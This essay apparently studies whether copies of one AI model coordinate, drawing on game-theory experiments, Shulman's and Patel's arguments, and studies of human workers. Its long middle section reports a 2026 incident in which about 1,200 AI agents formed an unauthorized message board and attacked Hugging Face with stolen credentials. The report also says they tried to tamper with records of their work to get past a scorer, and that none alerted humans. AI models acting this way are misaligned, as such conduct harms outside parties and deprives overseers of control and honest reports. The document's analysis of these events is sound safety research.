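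Michael Woldemariam's *Insurgent Fragmentation in the Horn of Africa* (2018) argues that rebel groups tend to break apart when they gain or lose territory and to hold together during a stalemate. Members who fear defeat may disagree about how to survive, and those who are winning need their allies less. Baghdadi's break with Zawahiri fits the argument about winning, since Baghdadi's group was expanding at the time. Levitsky and Way thought that outside threats held revolutionary regimes together, but those regimes had already won and controlled a state.

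A breakaway group may be more united than the organization it left. Evan Perkoski argued in *Divided, Not Conquered* (2022) that splinter groups whose members left over one shared grievance hold together better than those whose members left for several reasons. Some highly unified groups may therefore be unified because of an earlier split, and anyone who studies only the splinter will miss the disagreement that produced it.

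## Copies of one model: the arguments and the experiments

Leaders of orders, parties and armies could only make their members more alike, through recruitment and training, but an AI developer can run one trained model in many sessions at once. Each session is a copy, or instance, of the model. All copies have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to a given text. They therefore start with the same skills, mistaken beliefs and tendencies, such as a readiness to share or to bargain hard.

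Copies of one model can receive different information after their sessions start. One copy may have instructions to write a program and another to find faults in it. Each works from its own context, and some keep notes from earlier sessions. Most systems also choose their words partly at random, so two copies with identical instructions can give different answers. Copies are more alike than two officers from the same academy, but like those officers, they can have different information about the same situation.

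### Shulman's superorganisms

An early argument that copies could act as one body concerned simulated people. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered software that would mimic a particular human brain closely enough to do its owner's job. Nobody has built such an emulation. He argued that emulations would tend to form "superorganisms", groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims:

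1. A saved emulation has particular motives and loyalties, and every copy starts with them.
2. People can learn what these are by putting copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and by observing the software directly.
3. Copies that have different experiences may come to value different things.
4. If copies accept deletion after a limited time, fresh copies of the saved state can replace them before their values drift.
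5. Any number of copies can then have the same stable motives, and can solve collective action problems without laws to bind them.
6. Such groups would be more productive, so they would outcompete emulations that try to avoid deletion.

Copies have their greatest advantage over human recruits at the second step. The Jesuits had to test every man for years, whereas testing one copy provides evidence about all of them. But testing can miss rare faults. Suppose a copy misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 staged situations would miss the fault about 90% of the time, yet if a million copies each met one new situation, about 100 would misbehave. If they all met the same triggering situation on the same day, they might all misbehave at once.

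The drawback of the fourth step is that a fresh copy doesn't know what the old one learned. If a job takes two hours to learn and each copy lasts eight hours, copies spend a quarter of their time relearning it. Shulman proposed saving the emulation's state after it has learned the job and making new copies from that. However, the learning may have changed the emulation's values, so someone would have to test the new state too.

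The argument also works only if copies accept deletion, which depends on whether their goals are indexical, meaning that they refer to the copy itself. A copy that wants the project to succeed can let another copy finish it, while one that wants to survive will try to escape. Shulman thought copies could be willing to accept deletion because some people already hold suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys his body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. He added that even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another.

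An operator can close a language model's session without its consent, so replacing a copy is easier than replacing an emulation would be. The replacement is less complete if the new session reads the old one's notes, since these may contain whatever changed the first copy's behaviour.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate quite poorly. He doubted that values sit in a small part of a mind that can be copied and checked separately from the rest. As copies adapt to different tasks, their values may also diverge, and finding and removing the differences could take substantial resources. A single version with the best average performance across all tasks may also do each task worse than a specialist. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains Shulman expected, though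 he accepted that copies of one worker would coordinate "a bit better".

Hanson also pointed out that in both species and human organizations, small units share values much more than large ones do. This is weaker evidence, because neither a species nor a firm has ever been able to copy a fully formed adult. His point about specialization is harder to answer, since it applies to copies as much as to people.

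### Patel's firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied a similar idea to future AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he imagined Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He wrote that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than the firm's profits or lack the judgement to see what matters most. He gave a 25% chance that the essay as a whole roughly describes how such firms will work.

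Copying the chief executive might align motives and judgement, but it would also create 30,000 separate contexts. If each copy wrote a 200-word daily report, someone would have to make sense of six million words a day. Patel expected a central AI system to absorb what the copies had learned with almost no miscommunication, through summaries, direct exchange of their internal representations or changes to its weights. His firm therefore depends on solving the merging problem that Hanson raised. He also expected many of the copies to be specialized, "distilled" versions. Their weights would no longer be identical, so testing one would provide less evidence about the others.

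### Same weights, separate payoffs

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether copies cooperate when each has its own score. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, groups of seven AI agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, regardless of who had contributed. Agents could also choose between two groups, one in which members could pay to reward or punish one another and one in which they could not.

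If all seven agents are in one group, each token an agent puts in the pool returns about 0.23 tokens to that agent and 1.37 to the other six combined. An agent that cares only about its own tokens therefore contributes nothing, while one that values the others' tokens at least 56% as much as its own contributes everything. The prompt did not tell the agents whether to care about the others' tokens.

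| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices to give 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning is not enough to produce cooperation and may undermine it. The free riding by o1-mini shows that identical weights do not guarantee cooperation. The evidence about reasoning is weaker, because every reasoning model in the study came from OpenAI, two had only one run, and o3-mini at medium effort always gave more than 5 tokens. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

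A larger study found that a model's developer mattered more than its reasoning ability. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players score 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot versions.

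The models differ less cleanly than Affonso's range suggests. GPT-5 Nano played scripted opponents, other models and itself. Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only scripted opponents, once in each setting, so the models at the two ends of the range faced different opponents. Models from the same developer also varied widely, with OpenAI's ranging from 1.5% to 53.7%. A firm that replaced one model with its successor could therefore get staff that behaved quite differently, even if each generation consisted of perfect copies.

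Copies might cooperate for a selfish reason that people lack. Suppose a player thinks the other copy will match its choice with probability q. With the scores above, its expected score is 3q if it cooperates and 5 − 4q if it defects, so cooperation looks better once q exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica told four models that they were playing either another AI agent or themselves. Telling models they were playing themselves significantly changed how much they cooperated, but didn't always increase it.

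Instructions can also set copies against one another. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) divided six copies of a model into two teams for tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Depending on the tournament, the prompt told each copy to seek the highest personal score, the highest group score or both. These goals conflict when teammates play each other, because defecting always gains the defector one or two points but reduces the pair's total by one or three.

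Copies of two of the three models cooperated most when they had both goals and met teammates as well as rivals. Copies of the third, Cogito, were especially cooperative when they met only rivals, and Tonini and Galke suspected that Cogito understood the game less well. Because the team structure and the wording of the goal changed together, the experiment can't show which of them increased cooperation. The experiment does show how easily an employer could give copies competing aims, for instance by ranking them against one another.

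### Drift through context

An agent's behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay the same. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents from one model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds. The prompt told each agent to maximize its long-term reward and said that another round was very likely. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

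Showing the models a longer history of earlier rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95% or more. One of the largest falls was in the prisoner's dilemma, where copies of GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when they could see two rounds and 21% when they could see 80. Liu and colleagues think that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which stays in view for many rounds and makes further retaliation more likely.

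To check whether the prompt's length was the cause, they replaced the real history with an equally long invented record of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered. They also trained Mistral-7B further on examples of forward-looking reasoning from one of the games. When the model was then given an 80-round history, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. But 98% of the chosen examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

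These results support Shulman's worry about drift, though the agents' conduct changed rather than any stated goal. They also complicate his remedy of frequent replacement. When agents could see no history, cooperation in the public goods and trust games was close to zero, because nobody could reward good behaviour or respond to bad. Replacing agents often would remove old grudges, but it would also remove the record that lets self-interested agents cooperate. It works best for copies that already share a goal and don't need reciprocity to cooperate.

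### Cooperation or a fixed rule

Copies of a model may cooperate successfully without responding to their situation at all. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six copies of a model play a ten-round game. Each copy started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in every round. If the pool fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's remaining units with probability p.

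The group does best by paying nothing when p is below one half, and by paying exactly 120 when p is above it, for example with each member paying 2 per round and keeping 20 units. At p = 0.1, six copies that pay nothing keep 36 units each on average, compared with 20 if they meet the target.

A copy that calculates all this will pay 2 a round when p is 0.9, and so will a copy that always pays 2. A game among copies at that one risk level can't tell them apart. Huynh and colleagues therefore varied the risk from zero to certainty, with 110 games for each model:

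| Model | Average payment per copy at zero risk | Games that met the target, all risk levels | Achievable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 80% |

Four of the five models paid into the pool even when there was no risk, which helped nobody. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk but about the same amount at every positive risk. Grok 4.20 always met the target but lost the most, because its copies kept paying after the pool was full.

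The researchers also ran 1,000 games in which a single copy played with five scripted partners. Only 186 copies played perfectly, all in games where the best strategy happened to be the equal share. The copies reacted to their partners, but much less to the risk.

When the researchers asked in separate calls which strategy paid better on average, three of the models mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments hardly changed. Strong caution might explain this when there is some risk, but two of the three also paid when there was none. Interviewing a copy is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does, which makes the testing in Shulman's second step harder.

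A sentence in the prompt had a larger effect at zero risk. When the prompt used neutral wording and told each copy that only its own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18.0 to 0.3 and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. Copies with identical weights can therefore behave very differently depending on the goal the prompt assigns.

### Errors in common

Copies of Qwen3-235B failed in the same way at the same time. They usually contributed 2 units each per round for nine rounds, for a total of 108, and then nearly all contributed nothing in the last round. Every group would have met the target if its members had repeated their previous move. Adding one copy of Grok 4.20, which over-contributes, to five copies of Qwen was enough for the group to meet the target in most games. But mixing models did not always help. Groups of six Gemini copies always met the target, while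 groups of five Gemini copies and one Qwen copy met it in only 11 of 30 games.

Even different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance 33% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar errors across developers.

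Copies should agree in their errors even more often, though randomness in their answers allows some correction. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on 10%, and right two-thirds of the time on the rest. Its accuracy is 80%. Majority voting among more copies raises this towards 90% but never beyond it, because every copy fails on the same 10% of questions. The envoys reached about 94% with five independent reports, each as accurate as this model. A copy that reviews another copy's work can catch a careless slip but will tend to repeat a misconception.

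The same likeness can help when copies need to match. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had copies try to settle on one name from a list of ten. They agreed quickly when they all saw the list in the same order, but much of that agreement came from a shared tendency to pick the same items rather than from negotiation. When each copy saw the names in a different order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth.

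### From small games to long tasks

Bin Tareaf ran 12 models through five kinds of game and found that some results depended on trivial details. Listing two actions in the opposite order reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Such extreme sensitivity was unusual. Presenting the same information differently altered behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changing what the agents were told or how they were set up altered it in 56 of 111.

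Models may also repeat published results from their training data. In one altered bargaining game, a player who refused an offer received 40 points, and so should have refused any offer below 40. Of the 12 models, only the one trained for reasoning used that cutoff. Bin Tareaf concluded that such simulations support only exploratory claims about human societies. The models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so larger ones may be less fragile.

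A few hundred rounds of a game are enough to refute the claim that copies always cooperate because their weights match. But most of these games score each copy separately, which creates the conflict of interest that a firm would try to avoid. Patel's firm would give every copy the same objective, so free riding by o1-mini is not direct evidence against it.

Short games also miss rare behaviour. If a copy departs from its instructions in one step out of 1,000, about 1% of ten-step games will include a departure, compared with almost all 5,000-step tasks. On long tasks, copies may also write to one another, divide the work, use tools and decide what to report, and success may be hard to define. A closer test of Patel's claim would give teams of copies and teams of mixed models the same long task with one shared score, then compare their results and how much checking each team needed.

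### Whose goals the copies share

Copies that agree completely with one another may still want something their principal does not. The legionnaires in Algiers followed one another faithfully while their regiment rebelled against the government. Shulman saw this danger in his own proposal, writing that billions of matching copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that might uphold either a liberal constitution or permanent totalitarianism. Patel likewise expected a worse principal-agent problem between an AI firm's staff, who would know everything about it, and its outside shareholders, who would know almost nothing.

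Rauba and colleagues separate two difficulties in delegating to AI agents. A principal may not know what kind of agent it is hiring, or may not see what the agent does afterwards. Copying helps with the first difficulty, because the principal can learn about the other copies by testing one, but it does little about the second. A supervising agent can't easily interpret another agent's weights, and the explanation it receives may leave out much of the reasoning behind a decision. Using a copy of the workers as the supervisor would not solve this if their shared goal were itself the problem, because the supervisor would have no reason to report them.

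It may also be unclear which copies count as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that starts 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. An AI agent somewhere in the resulting chain connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. The law might treat the assistant and its copies as one agent because they began alike, or as 18 because each had its own task and memory. Arbel and colleagues want to draw the boundary around stable, coherent goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it hinders that agent's goals.

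One proposal is a legal body called an A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. It would hold money and computing power, and act only through a secure digital certificate. The agents in charge would have reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, because others could waste or steal the resources. A-corps whose agents chose badly would lose money and disappear, leaving those with coherent goals.

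Arbel and colleagues do not assume that copies can trust one another. They expect the managing agents to run audits, monitor subordinates and test any new agents they create, all of which are agency costs. Their mechanism works only if agents' goals last long enough for a fine to matter, but one sentence in a prompt or a long record of past defections can change how present models act. Even if coherent A-corps did emerge, competition would favour those that kept their resources, whether or not their goals were the ones their human owners intended.

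## Twelve hundred AI agents on a shared message board, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well about 1,200 AI agents, most of them copies of one model, could hack software. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but they worked together for days, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents ran for several days, whereas researchers had mostly studied copies of a model in short games.

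*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents cooperated. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

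The three investigators couldn't read so much text themselves, so they relied heavily on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that the results may make the agents they studied look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were, and they can't rule out that Sol lied. Simple counts of messages are therefore more reliable than findings about motives.

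The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not cover similar message boards that had appeared during training since May, or agents breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

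### How the agents found one another

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other method. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task without knowing it.

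On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment. But all the sandboxes fetched software from the same internal store, and agents could see traces of one another's activity there. Late on 8 July an agent decided its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the store. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

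About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

No more than about 6% of the agents OpenAI launched ever used the board. The investigators' transcripts come almost entirely from agents that did, so they can't show how a typical copy would have behaved.

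The attack began after agents on the board started looking for Hugging Face credentials. It grew quickly on 11 July, and by that afternoon it accounted for about 60% of the board's traffic. Early the next morning a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement a week later.

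### Handovers, owners and vetoes

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and findings. The new agent thanked the founder and skipped work that the notes described as finished. It then reasoned that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and became the board's main coordinator.

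The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Its share was nearer 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators took over the attack. These percentages are uncertain because they combine two ways of recognizing an assignment. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

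Most messages did something other than assign work. Wijk and colleagues sorted them by the labels that agents put at the beginning:

| Type of message, 7–13 July | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions or requests | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% |
| Claiming, assigning, pausing or vetoing work | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The table leaves out files and about 75,000 unsorted entries, most of which were probably pieces of files. Like the Jesuits with their letters, the agents mostly used messages to tell distant colleagues what someone had found. Although they wanted the same result, they still had to spend much of their effort sharing findings.

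They also developed rules for shared work. An agent could own a file or a project, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent on the team had a copy but hesitated, since only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked at how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When the owner came back, it thanked the other agent and kept the replacement.

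The board became hard to read as it grew. On the evening of 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox to avoid the long main list, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem and came up with the same solution, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. Other agents copied the second one, and the practice spread.

Agents often understood messages that seemed to have too little context to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copying models gave the agents the benefit that Prat thought armies gain by training officers in a few schools.

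### Where coordination failed

The rules worked unevenly. One agent kept to a hold while noting that many others were violating it. Another proposed a risky action and promised to wait for objections, then went ahead after about 40 seconds. Few agents could have read the proposal in that time, so their silence was no evidence that they agreed.

A third agent asked others to leave a shared file alone, then found that someone had changed it. In its reasoning, it blamed someone "reckless or malign". An agent that had missed the request could have made the same change, and the third agent could not tell which had happened. Agents in a group with one purpose can therefore still come to suspect sabotage.

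The board also had no way to check who had written a message. On 13 July an agent admitted it had confused two names and posted as another agent, which set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, so readers could check that a message came from the same sender as earlier ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

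Signatures resemble Jensen and Meckling's bonding costs, since agents spent effort to guarantee their own messages. But an accident prompted the signatures, and loyal agents also need to know whose instructions they are reading.

### A false belief about the scorer

The most damaging failure was a mistake the agents shared. Within hours of the first message, they had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and wrongly concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them.

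OpenAI had not set up any such check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack on Hugging Face, they instead spent most of their effort looking for ways around the nonexistent check, including trying to tamper with records of their own work. The attack itself was mainly a search for information about the scorer.

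The twelve hundred agents were like the envoys who all rely on one report. Their agreement added little evidence because it came largely from the same reading of the same paper. The founder also passed the belief on to the coordinator, which then assigned hundreds of agents to projects that depended on it, whereas a lone agent with this belief would have wasted only its own budget.

Agents on the board did correct some other errors. Their computing environments sometimes restarted in waves, and one agent confidently predicted the time of the next wave from very little data. The wave did not come, and other agents quickly pointed this out. They could not check claims about the scorer in the same way, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not report its score.

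Cooperation let the agents achieve things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. But by 13 July the agents had not found a general way to get past the check they imagined, and the investigators couldn't determine how much of the coordination had helped the agents and how much had distracted them.

### Sacrifices for the group

Some agents ran experiments to learn more about the scorer and their environment, even though these could end their own runs or ruin their chance of passing. The coordinator appointed recruiters to look for volunteers, especially agents with little budget left. Early on 9 July, one agent urged another to run a test that might permanently crash its system. The second agent announced the test and never reported back, and others soon warned everyone not to repeat it.

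Recruiters could be insistent, and pressing a doubter to conform is one of the signs of groupthink. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it was poisoned anyway, that the result would help hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned an instinct not to waste its remaining budget, but also fairness and keeping its word. It appears to have agreed, but the investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

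Many of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they had little to lose. Suppose an experiment would raise each of 300 other agents' chances of passing by 0.1 percentage points, for a total gain of 0.3 passes. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to value another agent's pass 1.7 times as much as its own to give up that chance for the experiment. An agent that believed it was poisoned and had only a 1% chance would have to value another's pass just over 3% as much as its own.

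But the belief about poisoning was false. An agent that had seen its flag could have passed by submitting it, so it was giving up far more than it thought. The shared mistake made members more willing to sacrifice themselves and gave recruiters an argument they probably believed.

Some agents put their own task first. One agent, the first to propose a type of experiment on the scorer, prepared its own version but deleted it minutes before submitting. It had estimated that the experiment would add little and carry a substantial risk of failure.

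Wijk and colleagues looked for free riding but did not notice any. An agent could have worked only on its own task while encouraging others to do the generally useful work, but most shared their discoveries freely and joined whatever project was under way. A small fraction stayed focused on their own tasks, and agents generally preferred work that would also help themselves. One considered keeping a method private for a while, partly to keep a crowd of other agents from starting to use it.

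The result differs from that of the public goods game in which copies of o1-mini gave little, but in that game every token an agent contributed left it with fewer tokens. Posting a discovery on the board used only a little of an agent's budget, and one agent's success took nothing from another's.

### Objections that stayed on the board

Agents often recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack started, over 90% took part, though some only briefly. One of them reasoned that it should continue, even though the attack was out of scope, because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

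Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused entirely because it judged the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and asked the board for consent first. An agent that had probably also taken part in the attack vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

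No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If each of the 1,300 agents had a 1% chance of alerting someone, independent of the others, the chance of all of them staying silent would have been about two in a million. With a 0.1% chance each, it would have been about 27%. But the agents were not independent. They had similar training and read the same board, so if one was disposed to stay silent, nearly all of them probably were. In the Canadian Airborne Regiment, soldiers' loyalty to one another could make six witnesses no more useful to a commander than one. A thousand copies of an agent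 could also be no more useful than one, even without any loyalty among them.

### Why the agents cooperated

The agents might have cooperated because they cared about one another's success, because the same solution would help them all, because training had taught them to collaborate, or because they treated messages from other agents as instructions. An analysis agent read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and tagged every motive it found:

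| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

An agent could have several motives, and at least 18 of the 21 that wanted to help their peers also wanted information about the scorer. The analysis agent judged that understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. The tags also don't show whom the information was for, since an agent could want to understand the scorer to help itself, the group, or both.

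The figures are most consistent with the agents having identical incentives. Each agent seems to have had the indexical goal that its own run should pass, and one general method would have worked for all of them. If OpenAI had told the agents that only the ten best could pass, each agent would have had a reason to hide its discoveries.

Data from OpenAI further support this explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. The models and their training were the same across tasks, so the tasks must explain much of the difference in which agents took part. However, agents with solvable tasks had less reason to explore and may never have found the board, so this difference does little to explain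 why the agents that found it helped one another.

Incentives alone don't easily explain why an agent near the end of its run would pass on its notes, since it had little time left to benefit from help in return. Some agents described such actions as altruistic. One thought that keeping a discovery from others with their own deadlines might be unfair. Their written reasoning is some evidence that they gave weight to other agents' success, but it may not fully describe what caused their behaviour.

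Training could have produced the same conduct as a habit. OpenAI trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its frontier models learn to collaborate through an official tool, and OpenAI believes the habit spread to situations where the tool was switched off. It also found that agents sometimes improvised their own channels during training and that training reinforced this. In one training run that contributed to the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases became much more common. Such training resembles Jesuit formation, except that OpenAI did not intend it to encourage unauthorized communication.

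Instructions from peers probably contributed too. A quarter of the sampled agents had joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour, and one agent reasoned that it should "obey collective". OpenAI lists messages from peers among the causes of the incident. But no peer had instructed the agent that started the board to do so.

The agents did not need identical weights to cooperate, since copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined. But both models came from the same developer, so they probably shared many habits. The agents' instructions and software also mattered. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standing instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. These tests measured hacking, so they don't show whether the agents would also have cooperated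 less.

Researchers could test the explanations separately by changing one condition at a time in a properly sealed environment. They could make agents compete for a limited number of passes, remove the training in collaboration, or fill the board with messages from another developer's models. If agents still gave up their own chances when others' success could only hurt them, identical incentives could not explain it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such tests on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and ended access even for its own researchers.

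## The cases compared, with measurements from ordinary organizations

Economists studying human workers have come closer to changing one condition at a time. Two American studies, one of government buyers and one of students stuffing envelopes, measured how much better people work when they share an organization's goals. The participants had taken no vows and faced no enemy, so the results are easier to attribute to the shared goals.

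### Government buyers and the president's party

A US procurement officer buys goods and services for a federal department and oversees the contracts. She normally keeps her job when a new president takes office, so she may work for one whose party she opposes. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) matched personnel records with voter registrations and linked more than 15,000 officers to about 1.08 million contracts. They compared each officer's results under presidents of her own party with her results under presidents of the other party, so lasting differences in ability between Democratic and Republican officers can't explain their findings.

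The average contract ran 18.6% over its initial cost. A mismatch between officer and president added about 1.1 percentage points, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect came mostly from contracts above $25,000, where it was 1.8 points. For smaller contracts it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a $100,000 contract, the effect is $1,800, compared with an average overrun of about $28,000 for large contracts. Mismatched officers also had longer delays on contracts expected to last at least 148 days. Large and long contracts depend more on the officer's own effort and judgement, so a shared goal should matter most there.

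Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that mismatched officers received more contracts or harder ones, or that good work raised their chances of promotion less than it did for other officers. They think mismatched officers had lower morale and made less effort. In a staff survey with 5.6 million responses, people who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their department's mission under Democratic presidents. But the survey had no question about party, so the researchers estimated it from sex, minority status and department. Politically aligned staff also reported more constructive feedback and more trust in their supervisors, so some of the improvement may have come from better information.

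The loss may be small because an officer can take pride in a well-run contract whoever is president. People unwilling to serve under the other party may also have avoided the civil service. Party is also only a rough measure of what an officer wants from a routine contract, such as one to repair a roof.

### Letters for the wrong candidate

In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) studied a much sharper conflict. During the 2012 presidential election, they randomly assigned 207 people at an American college to prepare campaign letters for Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. The researchers had recorded each participant's politics beforehand. Participants had 15 minutes and received $20, and some also earned 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

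| | Letters with flat pay | Letters with pay per letter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the preferred party's candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Assigned to the other candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

Across both kinds of pay, matched workers completed 72% more letters than mismatched ones. Much of the gap came from people who refused to work. About a third of the mismatched workers completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched workers. Among those who did some work, a match raised output by about 19%.

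The 72% figure also combines the benefit of belief with the harm of opposition. To separate them, Carpenter and Gong compared both groups with people who gave nothing to either campaign when offered $100 to divide. Matched workers produced 27% more than this fairly indifferent group, and mismatched workers produced 43% less. The indifferent group was not randomly assigned, so these figures are less reliable than the 72%. They suggest that an organization gains more by keeping out opponents than by replacing indifferent workers with believers.

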